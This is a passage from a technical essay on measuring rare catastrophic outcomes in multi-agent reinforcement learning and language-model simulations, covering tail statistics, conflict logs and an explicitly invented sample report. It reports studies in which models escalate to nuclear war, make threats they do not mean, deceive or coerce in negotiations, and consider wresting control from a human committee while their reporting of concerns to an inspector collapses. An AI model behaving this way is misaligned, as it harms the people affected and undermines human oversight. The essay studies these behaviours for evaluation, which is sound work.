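This pattern violates the independence condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites it as evidence that the reward hypothesis excludes risk-sensitive goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the view that expected utility describes all rational preferences. A defender of that view can still call Allais's choosers irrational, but an evaluator who reports only the mean settles that question for every reader. Given the full distributions, one reader could apply a logarithmic utility to systems A and B, and another could reject any system that collapses more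 than once in 10,000 episodes. Neither could do so knowing only that both systems average 199.8 apples.

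## Which statistics would show the rare episode?

Readers who have the result of every episode can weigh the risk for themselves. Most will also want a few summary numbers, which must change noticeably when one episode in a hundred goes badly wrong. Suppose system A is now the one that sometimes collapses. It returns 200 apples in 99% of episodes and 0 in the other 1%, because its agents destroy each other at the start. System B returns 198 every time, so both average 198. Several statistics can distinguish the two systems, but each misses some information about the returns.

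### Counting catastrophic episodes

The most direct statistic is the event rate. If $k$ of $n$ episodes are catastrophic, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

A's rate is 1% and B's is 0. The count and the confidence interval belong next to the rate, because one disaster in 100 episodes and 30 in 3,000 both give 1%. The usual exact 95% interval has a lower limit $p_L$, at which $k$ or more disasters would have only a 2.5% chance, and an upper limit $p_U$, at which $k$ or fewer would:

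$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.025.$$

One disaster in 100 episodes gives a 95% confidence interval for the disaster rate of 0.03% to 5.4%, and 30 in 3,000 gives 0.7% to 1.4%. If there were no disasters in n episodes, the upper 95% limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

The event rate ignores severity. A's rate would still be 1% if each disaster reduced the return by a million apples instead of 200. Evaluators can fix this by also reporting the average loss per catastrophic episode. For A, multiplying the two numbers gives the 2 apples missing from the mean (0.01 × 200). A harder problem is deciding which episodes were catastrophic, because a list of returns is not enough to tell.

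### Quantiles

A quantile needs only the returns. The $\alpha$-quantile is the lowest return $x$ such that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes return $x$ or less:

$$q_\alpha = \min\{x : P(R \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

The 5% quantile, or 5th percentile, is 200 for A and 198 for B, so an evaluator relying on it would prefer A. A's quantile would still be 200 if its disasters lowered the return by a million apples. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) criticises *value at risk*, the quantile that banks use to measure risk, for ignoring severity in this way.

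Moving the cut-off to 1% doesn't help much. Exactly 1% of A's episodes return 0, so the cut-off falls on the boundary between the disasters and the peaceful episodes. In an evaluation of 1,000 episodes, the tenth-worst return is 0 about 54% of the time and 200 otherwise. Running more episodes doesn't fix this, because the sample quantile can still be either 0 or 200 from one evaluation to the next.

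Quantiles can also hide a risk that is spread over several games. Suppose agents play two separate games and have a 0.9% chance of ruin in each. The 1st percentile of the return in each game is 200, the same as the return without ruin. But the chance of ruin in at least one game is about 1.8%, so the 1st percentile of the combined return is 200 out of a possible 400.

### The average of the worst episodes

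CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, takes severity into account. If $R_{(1)}$ is the lowest return in the sample, $R_{(2)}$ the next lowest and so on, the estimate from $n$ episodes is

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{(i)}, \qquad m = \alpha n.$$

Acerbi and Tasche prove that this average settles down as the sample grows, even when the quantile does not. It separates A from B, but the result depends heavily on the fraction:

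| | Mean | Worst 10% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: always 198 | 198 | 198 | 198 | 198 |
| A: disaster in 1 of 100 | 198 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| A with disaster in 1 of 1,000 | 199.8 | 198 | 180 | 0 |

The worst tenth of A's episodes contains one disaster for every nine peaceful episodes, so it averages 180. If the disaster becomes ten times rarer, the worst tenth is 99% peaceful and averages 198, almost the peaceful score. In general, if disasters return 0 at a rate $p$ and $\alpha$ is at least $p$,

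$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = 200\left(1 - \frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in a chosen worst fraction of episodes, shows how bad the disasters are only if that fraction is no larger than the rate of disasters. A larger fraction mixes ordinary episodes into the average, as the mean does.

Random variation in peaceful returns makes a rare disaster even harder to detect. If peaceful returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, the worst tenth of peaceful episodes averages about 165. A disaster in one of every 1,000 episodes lowers that average only to about 163.

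Evaluators don't know in advance how often catastrophic episodes occur, so they should report the average return over several fractions of the worst episodes. The sample size limits how small these fractions can be. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, run 100 episodes per policy and average the ten worst, which they acknowledge is a small basis for an estimate. Guo and colleagues used 30 episodes to check their payoffs, and 1% of that sample is less than one episode. Two papers' figures are comparable only if they use the same fraction, because averaging a smaller fraction of the worst episodes in the same sample always gives an equal or worse result.

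The result also depends on how CVaR is defined. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the average of all returns at or below the quantile. For A, the 10% quantile is 200. Every episode is at or below 200, so this definition averages them all and gives 198, the same as for B. Acerbi and Tasche warn that definitions that agree for smoothly varying outcomes can differ when many outcomes are tied. Sorting the episodes and averaging the lowest tenth avoids the problem.

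Chan and colleagues also distinguish between risk across training runs and risk across episodes of one trained policy, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) adopts this distinction. Suppose nine of A's ten training runs always return 200, and the tenth returns 0 in one episode out of ten. The overall mean is still 198, but the worst tenth of runs averages 180, and the worst tenth of that one policy's episodes averages 0. If all ten policies instead failed in 1% of episodes, the worst tenth of runs would average 198, and the worst tenth of each policy's episodes would average 180. Discarding the one faulty policy solves the problem in the first case, but discarding a policy doesn't help in the second because all ten fail equally often.

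A good tail can also mean that the agents do nothing. Two agents that stay in opposite corners of the orchard never fight, but they also fail to share it. Tetteh and Fleming point out that a policy can avoid harm by giving up on its task, so they recommend reporting both how often safe episodes occur and how much return those episodes earn.

### The worst observed episode

The simplest statistic about the tail is the lowest return in the sample, $W_n = \min_e R_e$. It can only stay the same or get worse as the evaluator runs more episodes. If $F(x)$ is the chance that an episode returns $x$ or less, the chance that the worst of $n$ independent episodes does so is

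$$P(W_n \le x) = 1 - \left(1 - F(x)\right)^n.$$

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same formula for the chance that at least one of $n$ queries to a language model exceeds a given level of risk. For A, the worst observed return is 0 in about 10% of ten-episode evaluations, 63% of 100-episode evaluations and practically all 1,000-episode evaluations.

The worst return falls as the number of episodes grows, even for agents that never fight. With the same bell curve as before, it averages 169 in 10 episodes, 150 in 100, 135 in 1,000 and 123 in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the risk of the most dangerous query to a language model rose predictably as they sampled more queries.

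An evaluator who runs 10,000 episodes would therefore report a lower minimum return than one who runs 10, even for the same agents. Minimums are comparable only when they come from the same number of episodes, such as 1,000. Someone with 10,000 episodes can divide them at random into ten groups of 1,000 and average the ten minimums. Even then, the minimum doesn't show whether the disaster happened once or 50 times.

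### The whole distribution

A graph can show all the returns at once. The *performance profile* that Agarwal and colleagues recommend plots the share of results above each possible score $\tau$. Built from single episodes instead of whole training runs, it is

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[R_e > \tau],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A's curve stays at 0.99 from 0 until just below 200. B's stays at 1 until just below 198 and then drops to 0. When returns are never negative, the area under the curve equals the mean, so both areas are 198. Readers can see both the common mean and the different ways of reaching it, and can read off any quantile.

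Agarwal and colleagues see it as an advantage that one outlier barely moves the curve. With 1,000 episodes, a single disaster moves it by at most 0.001, less than the thickness of the line on most plots. Researchers can make such an episode visible by using a logarithmic scale for the share of episodes at or below each return, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as the range from 10% to 100%.

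### The worst-off agent and the worst episode

Papers on social dilemmas often report a minimum of another kind, the return of the worst-off agent. It is known as the *Rawlsian minimum*, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the people with the least. It is easy to confuse with the worst episode:

$$\text{worst-off agent} = \min_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} R^i_e, \qquad \text{worst episode} = \min_e \sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i_e.$$

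The worst-off agent's figure is an average over episodes, so a rare disaster barely affects it. Two simple cases show how far apart the two minimums can be:

| Two agents | Worst-off agent | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|
| Each earns 100, except that both earn 0 in 1 of 100 episodes | 99 | 0 |
| One always earns 200 and the other always earns 0 | 0 | 200 |

Both Gallego and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* average each agent's return before taking the minimum. This suits their purpose of finding agents that the group regularly leaves behind. In one Cleanup experiment in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, the most productive group collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent earned nothing throughout and its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. The worst-off agent's return shows this exploitation, which involved no fighting.

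Evaluators can also report the lowest return of any agent in any episode, $\min_{e,i} R^i_e$. This can reveal an episode in which one agent's return is disastrously low but another's is high, which the worst collective return can miss. Like any minimum over episodes, it should be compared only between evaluations with the same number of episodes.

### A low return is not proof of a fight

A fight and a poor harvest can produce the same return, so statistics based on returns can't show which one happened. In the two-agent orchard, a collective return of 100 could result from a fight at step 500, the agents picking the orchard bare by then, or the agents being slow to find the apples.

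Fines make the total even harder to interpret. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* reports that one type of agent in Commons Harvest has an average collective return of −1,935, and that these agents almost stop harvesting or fire at one another. Since each hit lowers the total by 51, an episode with that return could contain 38 hits and 3 apples, or 50 hits and 615 apples. Gallego's agents that cleaned and never ate had an even lower total without any attacks.

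A cut-off on returns can also miss a fight. Any cut-off that flagged the earlier example of a fight at step 950 would also flag many peaceful episodes.

### What a conflict log should contain

Evaluators therefore need a record of what the agents did to each other. Political scientists have long kept such records for states. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*, describe a dataset of confrontations between 1816 and 2014 that includes the dates, the highest level of force, the number of deaths and the outcome. A log for learning agents could contain the following:

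| Entry | Why evaluators need it |
|---|---|
| Each threat, with its maker, demand and announced harm | To tell an executed threat from an unprompted attack |
| Whether the target gave in or refused | To see whether peace depends on submission |
| Whether the threat was carried out, and whether by choice or accident | To tell a bluff from a real threat |
| Who committed the first hostile act, with "unknown" as an option | To tell aggression from defence |
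| The loss to each side, as a range if uncertain | To tell mutual destruction from a one-sided attack |
| Whether play could recover | To catch fights that happen just before the reset |

Some of these entries are harder to fill in than they look. Gibler and Miller call an exchange of force an attack if they know who started it, and a clash if they don't. Their dataset normally lists the initiator as Side A, but in a clash Side A is the state with the lower country code, so it shouldn't be read as the aggressor. Gibler and Miller also dropped an older variable for whether the other side had responded with force, because a state that fought off an ambush could count as not having responded. For deaths, they give a minimum and a maximum instead of leaving the entry blank when the exact number is unknown.

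In a simulator, evaluators can save the state just before the first hit and replay the episode many times from there with the beam switched off. The difference in average returns estimates how much return each side lost because of the fight. To check recovery, they can let the game run for another 1,000 steps without a reset and see whether the agents start harvesting again.

Threats are harder to log in grid games, where agents don't speak. An agent that approaches with its beam ready may be making a threat or looking for apples. Evaluators can test which by replaying the scene with a partner that gives way and one that doesn't. They can ask language models to state their intentions directly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and publicly declare an intention each turn before acting. The action did not have to match the declaration,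 and the simulation recorded both.

### The highest level of escalation

With such a log, evaluators can also give each episode $e$ a level $H_e$, the most hostile act that any agent committed in it. They can then report the share of episodes that reached each level $h$ or higher:

$$\text{share}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[H_e \ge h].$$

Payne's models chose from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. He reported how often each model passed four thresholds: nuclear signalling, the use of tactical weapons, threats of strategic strikes, and full strategic war. A successful threat shows up in these figures even if nobody is harmed, but it can leave the collective return and the peace metric unchanged.

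However, the maximum does not show whether a model intended to escalate that far. Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised actions. A model's side reached full strategic war three times, but the model chose it only once. The other two times, the accident rule raised an already severe choice to the top of the ladder. The maximum also does not reflect repetition, so an episode with one hit can have the same level as an episode with a hundred.

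The numbers on such a scale are not true quantities either. Gibler and Miller warn that their own scale does not even put the actions in a strict order of severity. A declaration of war has a higher number than an attack, although a declaration alone kills nobody. Researchers should therefore report the share of episodes at each level rather than average the level numbers.

### A sample report

The benchmark and results below are invented for illustration. In "Disputed Orchard", two agents share an orchard for 1,000 steps and can remove each other temporarily or permanently. Six training runs each produced a pair of agents. The evaluators tested each pair, then matched the first agent from each run with the second agent from every other run. Before testing, they set the harm threshold for a catastrophic episode at 100 apples, half the typical harvest.

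| Illustrative results | Familiar partners | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 3,000 (6 pairs × 500) | 3,000 (30 pairings × 100) |
| Mean collective return (95% interval) | 199.8 (199.1–200.6) | 198.2 (197.2–199.2) |
| Catastrophic episodes | 3 | 30 |
| Event rate (95% interval) | 0.1% (0.02–0.3%) | 1% (0.7–1.4%) |
| 5th percentile of returns | 167 | 165 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 164 | 150 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 135 | 20 |
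| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 40 | 0 |
| Worst of 3,000 episodes | 12 | 0 |
| Worst-off agent's average return | 99 | 98 |
| Threats made / refused / carried out | 240 / 12 / 3 | 310 / 95 / 24 |
| Episodes with a threat or worse / a hit or worse / a permanent removal | 262 / 41 / 3 | 355 / 88 / 26 |
| Catastrophic episodes with a known / unknown initiator | 3 / 0 | 25 / 5 |
| Average loss in catastrophic episodes, less / more harmed side | 74 / 86 | 84 / 96 |
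| Catastrophic episodes from which play recovered | 0 of 3 | 4 of 30 |
| Catastrophic episodes involving an agent from run 4 | 1 of 3 | 27 of 30 |

When the agents meet strangers, the mean return falls by less than 1% and the 5th percentile by only 2 apples, but catastrophic episodes become ten times as common. In the log, strangers make somewhat more threats than familiar partners do, and they refuse 31% of threats, compared with 5% for familiar partners, which may explain the increase.

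The last row matters for interpreting the event rate because most of the catastrophic episodes involved agents from run 4. These agents took part in 1,000 of the 3,000 episodes between strangers, and 2.7% of those 1,000 were catastrophic, compared with 0.15% of the other 2,000. The interval of 0.7% to 1.4% assumes that episodes are independent, so it is too narrow as a prediction for agents from a new training run.

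## What have studies found when they recorded outcomes episode by episode?

No study of Harvest, Cleanup or a similar social dilemma appears to have published how often its agents ruined each other and how much they lost when they did. The nearest work, *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (2021), presents a way to build cautious agents for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt that limit how much they may lose by cooperating. Each agent starts with a small amount that it can risk on a partner who might defect. If the partner cooperates, the agent adds the gains to that amount and can cooperate more later. The paper doesn't measure how badly agents' worst episodes go.

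The evidence therefore comes from related settings: robots avoiding hazards, programs defending a computer network, and language models in simulations of war, meeting scheduling and a dwindling air supply. In each case, the researchers recorded the outcomes of individual episodes or runs, so we can compare them with the average.

### Within budget on average, far over it in the worst tenth

Tetteh and Fleming tested agents that each control a simulated robot, with no other agents present. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection for research on safe learning. Each task rewards the agent for doing it and separately counts the agent's safety violations at each step. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and its total count of violations should not exceed 25.

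The five algorithms they compared all try to keep the *average* cost within the budget. After training, Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy for 100 new episodes and calculated both the mean cost and the average cost of the ten worst episodes. On PointGoal1, the one navigation task on which they tested all five, they found the following:

| Algorithm | Training runs | Mean return | Mean cost | Worst tenth |
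|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO is the only algorithm an evaluator would approve on mean cost alone, but the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 139, more than five times the budget. Three of the algorithms that the evaluator would reject had lower costs in their worst episodes. CPO's worst tenth contributes 0.1 × 139 = 13.9 to its mean of 19, or about 73% of its total cost. The remaining episodes average less than 6.

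FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian show a similar gap. Their mean costs differ by only 3, but PPO-Lagrangian's worst tenth is 71% more costly.

Still, the CPO result is the exception among the nine combinations of algorithm and task that Tetteh and Fleming compare. In the other eight, the mean cost is at least 47. That was enough to reject those policies, although the mean greatly understated the cost of their worst episodes, which was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

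A later experiment produced a more extreme case. OQ-SAC, a controller that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, had a mean cost of 20 on a task called PointPush1, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. Since costs are never negative, the worst tenth can't average more than ten times the mean. Allowing for rounding, these figures are at that limit, so nearly all the cost came from one episode in ten. The other episodes were almost perfectly safe, but the robot's mean return was about zero, so it was not accomplishing anything.

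### Stricter constraints that removed the return and left the tail

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the worst episodes within budget using four kinds of stricter training:

- Some agents pursued reward only in states that they predicted to be safe.
- Some could see how much of the episode's budget was left, and paid a penalty once they had overspent it.
- Some faced a higher price for unsafe behavior when their recent episodes had been very costly.
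- Some predicted the range of costs that might follow each action, and avoided actions whose worst possibilities were bad.

All four methods failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the return on PointGoal1 fell toward zero, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming measured 17 policies on this task, including one without any constraint, and none met the budget in its worst tenth of episodes. Two of the methods did no better on a second task, PointButton1, where the return stayed near zero and the cost in the worst tenth was between 200 and 420. One possible reason they give is that the hazards lie where the robot has to go. Each of the 38 training runs in this part of the study used a different configuration or task with a single seed, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any individual figure.

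The same problem was solvable in tasks where a simulated body has to run without exceeding a speed limit. On one of them, HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 308 overall and 597 in the worst tenth of episodes. OQ-SAC reduced both to 0, with a return of 2,868 compared with 3,255 for SAC-Lagrangian. Training did not have to target the worst episodes specifically. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized only the mean cost also kept its worst tenth within budget, and so did SAC-Lagrangian in single-seed tests when its target for the mean cost was lowered from 25 to 10 or 5.

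Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference to how often an agent can be safe and successful in the same episode. OQ-SAC stayed within budget and earned a high return in every recorded HalfCheetah episode. On PointButton1, it was safe and earned a high return in only about 7% of episodes. The explanation fits all eight tasks in their main comparison. However, the tasks with a controllable tail all involved running and the rest all involved navigation, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

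Their results also show how averaging the worst tenth across policies can hide a failure. They trained OQ-SAC on the running task Walker2d with five seeds, and the worst tenth averaged 10.7 over the five policies, comfortably within the budget. But one policy's worst tenth was 28.3, which was over the budget, so the other four must have averaged about 6. Tetteh and Fleming avoided this problem by calling a method safe only if every seed passed.

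### The same event rate with very different harm

Could an evaluator skip the tail average and simply count the episodes that exceed the budget? In a small experiment with one seed for each setting, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1:

| Hazards | Episodes within budget | Mean return | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 2 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 62% | 27.3 | 82.3 |
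| 8 | 34% | 26.8 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 63% | 6.8 | 397.2 |

The policies with four and 16 hazards stayed within budget about equally often, but the worst episodes with 16 hazards had nearly five times the cost of the worst with four. The policy with two hazards stayed within budget most often, exceeding it in only six of 100 episodes, but its worst episodes had higher costs than those of the policies with one or four. Its ten worst episodes had a total cost of 1,162. The four that stayed within budget can have contributed at most 100 of that, so the six that exceeded it must have averaged at least 177.

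In a study of network defence, counting the episodes over budget revealed a problem that the mean missed. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, used a simulation in which five agents protect a company's computers from an intruder for 500 steps. Restoring a compromised computer removes the intruder but takes the machine offline. Agents that learn only from the security reward therefore have an incentive to restore far too many. Silva gave them a budget of 50 restorations per episode, and tested the main methods with three seeds and 200 episodes for each seed:

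| Method | Mean restorations | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-GAT, trained on reward only | 355.4 | 100% |
| ACD³-GAT, trained with budgets and a penalty on the tail | 48.2 | 13.8% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT, trained with budgets | 15.5 | 0.3% |

MAPPO-GAT exceeded the budget in every episode, so its mean is a reliable warning. But the mean for ACD³-GAT is misleading, because at 48.2 it is just within the budget even though about one episode in seven exceeded it.

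Silva's defenders share a goal and face an intruder that mostly follows a script, and Tetteh and Fleming's robots operate alone. Their results show that an average can hide rare bad outcomes in trained agents, but they can't show whether bargaining between agents causes such outcomes.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's simulation centers on bargaining and threats between two rival nuclear powers, each led by a language model. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides chose an action from the escalation ladder without seeing the other's choice.

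Each model took a side 14 times. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and reached the level of strategic threats in 76%. Those rates are high partly because the rules give territory to the side that escalates further in a turn, and territory decides the winner. Some scenarios also push the models toward violence. The text of one, called First Strike, says that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that hesitation means annihilation.

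GPT-5.2's behavior depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. In games without one, its median peak on the ladder was 175, the level at which a state moves tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline it was 900, between a threat to destroy cities (850) and a final warning before doing so (950). GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, so its overall record against other models, six wins and six losses, looks like that of an average player.

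The average level of GPT-5.2's actions reflected the change, rising from 78 to 200. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight of its deadline games, but the average was still far below 450, where actual nuclear use begins, because most of its turns were mild.

Gemini is a clearer example of an average hiding a rare event. Its mean action level was almost the same with a deadline (180) as without one (183), but one of its deadline games contained the tournament's only deliberate choice of full nuclear war. The three models' averages under deadlines were also close, at 180, 198 and 200, although Claude never went beyond threatening cities.

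### How many wars is three?

The three instances of full nuclear war all occurred in deadline games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Gemini launched on turn 4 of a First Strike game. GPT-5.2 reached the top of the ladder on turn 5 of a First Strike game and on turn 19 of a game called Regime Survival. Payne's appendix has no game-by-game list, so the two First Strike instances could belong to the same game, but they were probably separate because GPT-5.2 played two First Strike games, winning one and losing the other.

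Three wars in 21 games is a rate of 14%, with an exact 95% interval from 3% to 36%. If only two games had wars, the interval would be 1% to 30%. For the one deliberate launch, it would be 0.1% to 24%. These intervals assume the games were independent draws from one kind of crisis, but Payne varied the players and scenarios.

The sample is too small to show that deadlines cause full nuclear war. If the three games that ended in full nuclear war were distributed at random among the 21, all three would be among the 12 deadline games about one time in six. The evidence that deadlines changed GPT-5.2's general behavior is much stronger, since it used nuclear weapons in all eight of its deadline games and only one of its six others. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the effects of deadlines and scenarios can't be fully separated.

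Both of GPT-5.2's wars resulted from the accident rule, which can raise a nuclear-level action by one to three rungs. The chance of an accident is 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose the final warning at 950, which is one rung from the top, so any accident would cause full war. In the other, it chose a campaign of tactical strikes at 725, from which only a three-rung accident would do so.

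So the war rate depends on both the models' choices and the accident rate the designer picked. A model that stays at 950 for five turns, with a 10% chance of an accident each turn, has a 41% chance of starting a full war without ever choosing one. Halving the accident rate would reduce that to 23%. Counting how often the models put themselves one accident away from full war is therefore a better measure of their behavior than counting the three wars.

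Payne also examined 285 explicit conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The other side de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them and held its position or escalated after the rest, whereas theories of rare conflict often assume that targets usually give in. The models also made many threats that they had no apparent intention of carrying out. GPT-5.2 issued 241 of the 285 threats and Claude issued 34. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's opponents learned to discount its threats.

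### Asking the same question five times

A much larger study covers single decisions instead of whole crises. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a named state on nuclear policy. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by varying the state and the wording. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

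In the scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation 58% of the time, more than any other model. It also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, 1.9% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Because Gemini recommended no escalation about 30 times as often as a nuclear strike, its average level of escalation would mostly reflect its recommendations not to escalate.

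Answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, with such a mixture on 42% of prompts. These prompts produced 78% of its nuclear answers, so asking each question once would not have reliably shown which prompts could lead to a nuclear recommendation. Even five runs will miss a nuclear recommendation 77% of the time if a model makes one in 5% of its answers to a prompt.

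An average over states also hides a large difference. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference need not be bias, since real states have different nuclear doctrines. Their benchmark has no opponent that responds, so it can show that a model sometimes recommends a first step toward disaster, but not whether two models responding to each other would keep escalating until disaster occurred.

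### Coercion that gains nothing on average

The closest match to a failed bargain is an experiment in Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Inter-Agent Influence*, in which two AI assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users in at most 12 turns. The researchers told one assistant to get its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with negotiations in which they told it to be fair. For coercion, they gave it tools that could penalize the other side, so its threats were credible. They ran 100 negotiations for each pair of models in each condition.

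Deception raised the influencing assistant's mean score by about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persuasion and coercion raised it much less, because negotiations that ended without a deal largely offset the gains in others. Coercion would seem fairly harmless and barely effective from the mean alone.

Suppose an assistant scores 1 for its preferred meeting slot, 0.5 for a compromise and 0 for no meeting. If it always compromises, it averages 0.5. If it makes threats and wins its slot half the time, while the talks collapse the other half, it also averages 0.5, even though half of the meetings never take place.

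In this example, the difference would show up in the pair's *collective* score. The other assistant gets 0.5 from a compromise but nothing from a defeat or a breakdown, so the total falls from 1 to 0.5. Collective return can therefore reveal losses from conflict that one side's return hides, at least when breakdowns are this common. The study shows how coercion can turn compromises into a mixture of victories and failures, but not how often agents would coerce without being told to. Because a breakdown here meant only a missed meeting, the study also doesn't show whether agents would coerce when failure would ruin them.

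### When everyone waits for someone else

Groups can also fail completely without any threat. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to work as an organisation, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Every member learned from the same collective reward. The organisations' average score over 16 benchmarks that the model had not trained on rose from 46.3% before this training to 51.8% after 200 steps.

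The model at step 200 also produced the first deaths in a scenario about self-sacrifice. Seven crew members share a limited supply of breathing gas, and some have to leave so that the rest can survive until rescue. The crew drew lots, but nothing forced the losers to leave. In two runs the chosen agents deferred to the group, the group deferred back to them, and nobody left before the gas ran out. One agent chosen on the first day wrote that it was happy to go if the others thought it should, but it was still aboard on day seven.

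This crew would have looked cooperative if each agent had been scored on its stated willingness. Only the outcome of the whole run shows that no one acted. The benchmark average could not have revealed this either, since it rose over the same training. These runs are coordination failures with a catastrophic result, but they don't meet the definition used for catastrophic conflict because no one attacked or threatened anyone.

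Zarov and colleagues kept similar records of how the agents dealt with human overseers. In one scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee. None did so in 300 runs, although some agents considered it in most runs. But the share of runs in which anyone reported a concern to an independent inspector fell from 100% at step 50 to at most 7% from step 100 onward. A count of harmful actions would not have shown this change, because it would have been zero throughout.

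There were no takeovers in the 300 runs, but the runs were spread over ten stages of training, with 30 at each, and the model changed between stages. By the rule of three, the highest plausible rate of takeovers for the model at any one stage is about 10%. If the model had been the same in all 300 runs, the limit would be about 1%.

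## How can a conflict too rare to sample be found and its rate estimated?

Ordinary sampling becomes impractical once a conflict is rare enough. People who test robots and self-driving cars have the same problem and have found two ways to address it. One is to test the situations where failure is most likely, then correct the failure count for that choice. The other is to measure how close each test came to failure and extrapolate to a much larger number of tests. Both methods become harder to trust when the danger comes from another agent that can learn.

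### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

Uesato and colleagues used the first approach in reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator who started it in random poses would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, so the test would take longer than the training.

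To search more efficiently, Uesato and colleagues built a *failure predictor*, a neural network that estimates the chance of failure from a given starting state. The finished humanoid fell too rarely to provide examples, so they trained the predictor on records of earlier versions, which had fallen far more often. The records included the starting poses, and the network also took the stage of training as an input. Such a predictor can be useful even if it badly misjudges the size of the risk, because overestimating the danger of every pose tenfold would not change which poses rank highest.

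The search then takes three steps. The evaluator draws a large batch of random starting states, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with a new batch until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues tried it on five humanoids and five agents that drove a simulated car:

| Median result | Episodes to find a failure, random starts | Episodes to find a failure, guided search | Speed-up |
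|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |

On the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. A simpler method is to rerun the starting states that led to failures during training. It usually beat random testing on the humanoid, but for one of the five agents none of the old failures recurred.

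### Correcting for a biased search

The guided search shows that the humanoid can fall, but its fall rate in the chosen poses is far higher than in ordinary use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Suppose a starting state $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in ordinary use and $Q(x)$ in the test. The estimated failure rate from $n$ test episodes is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

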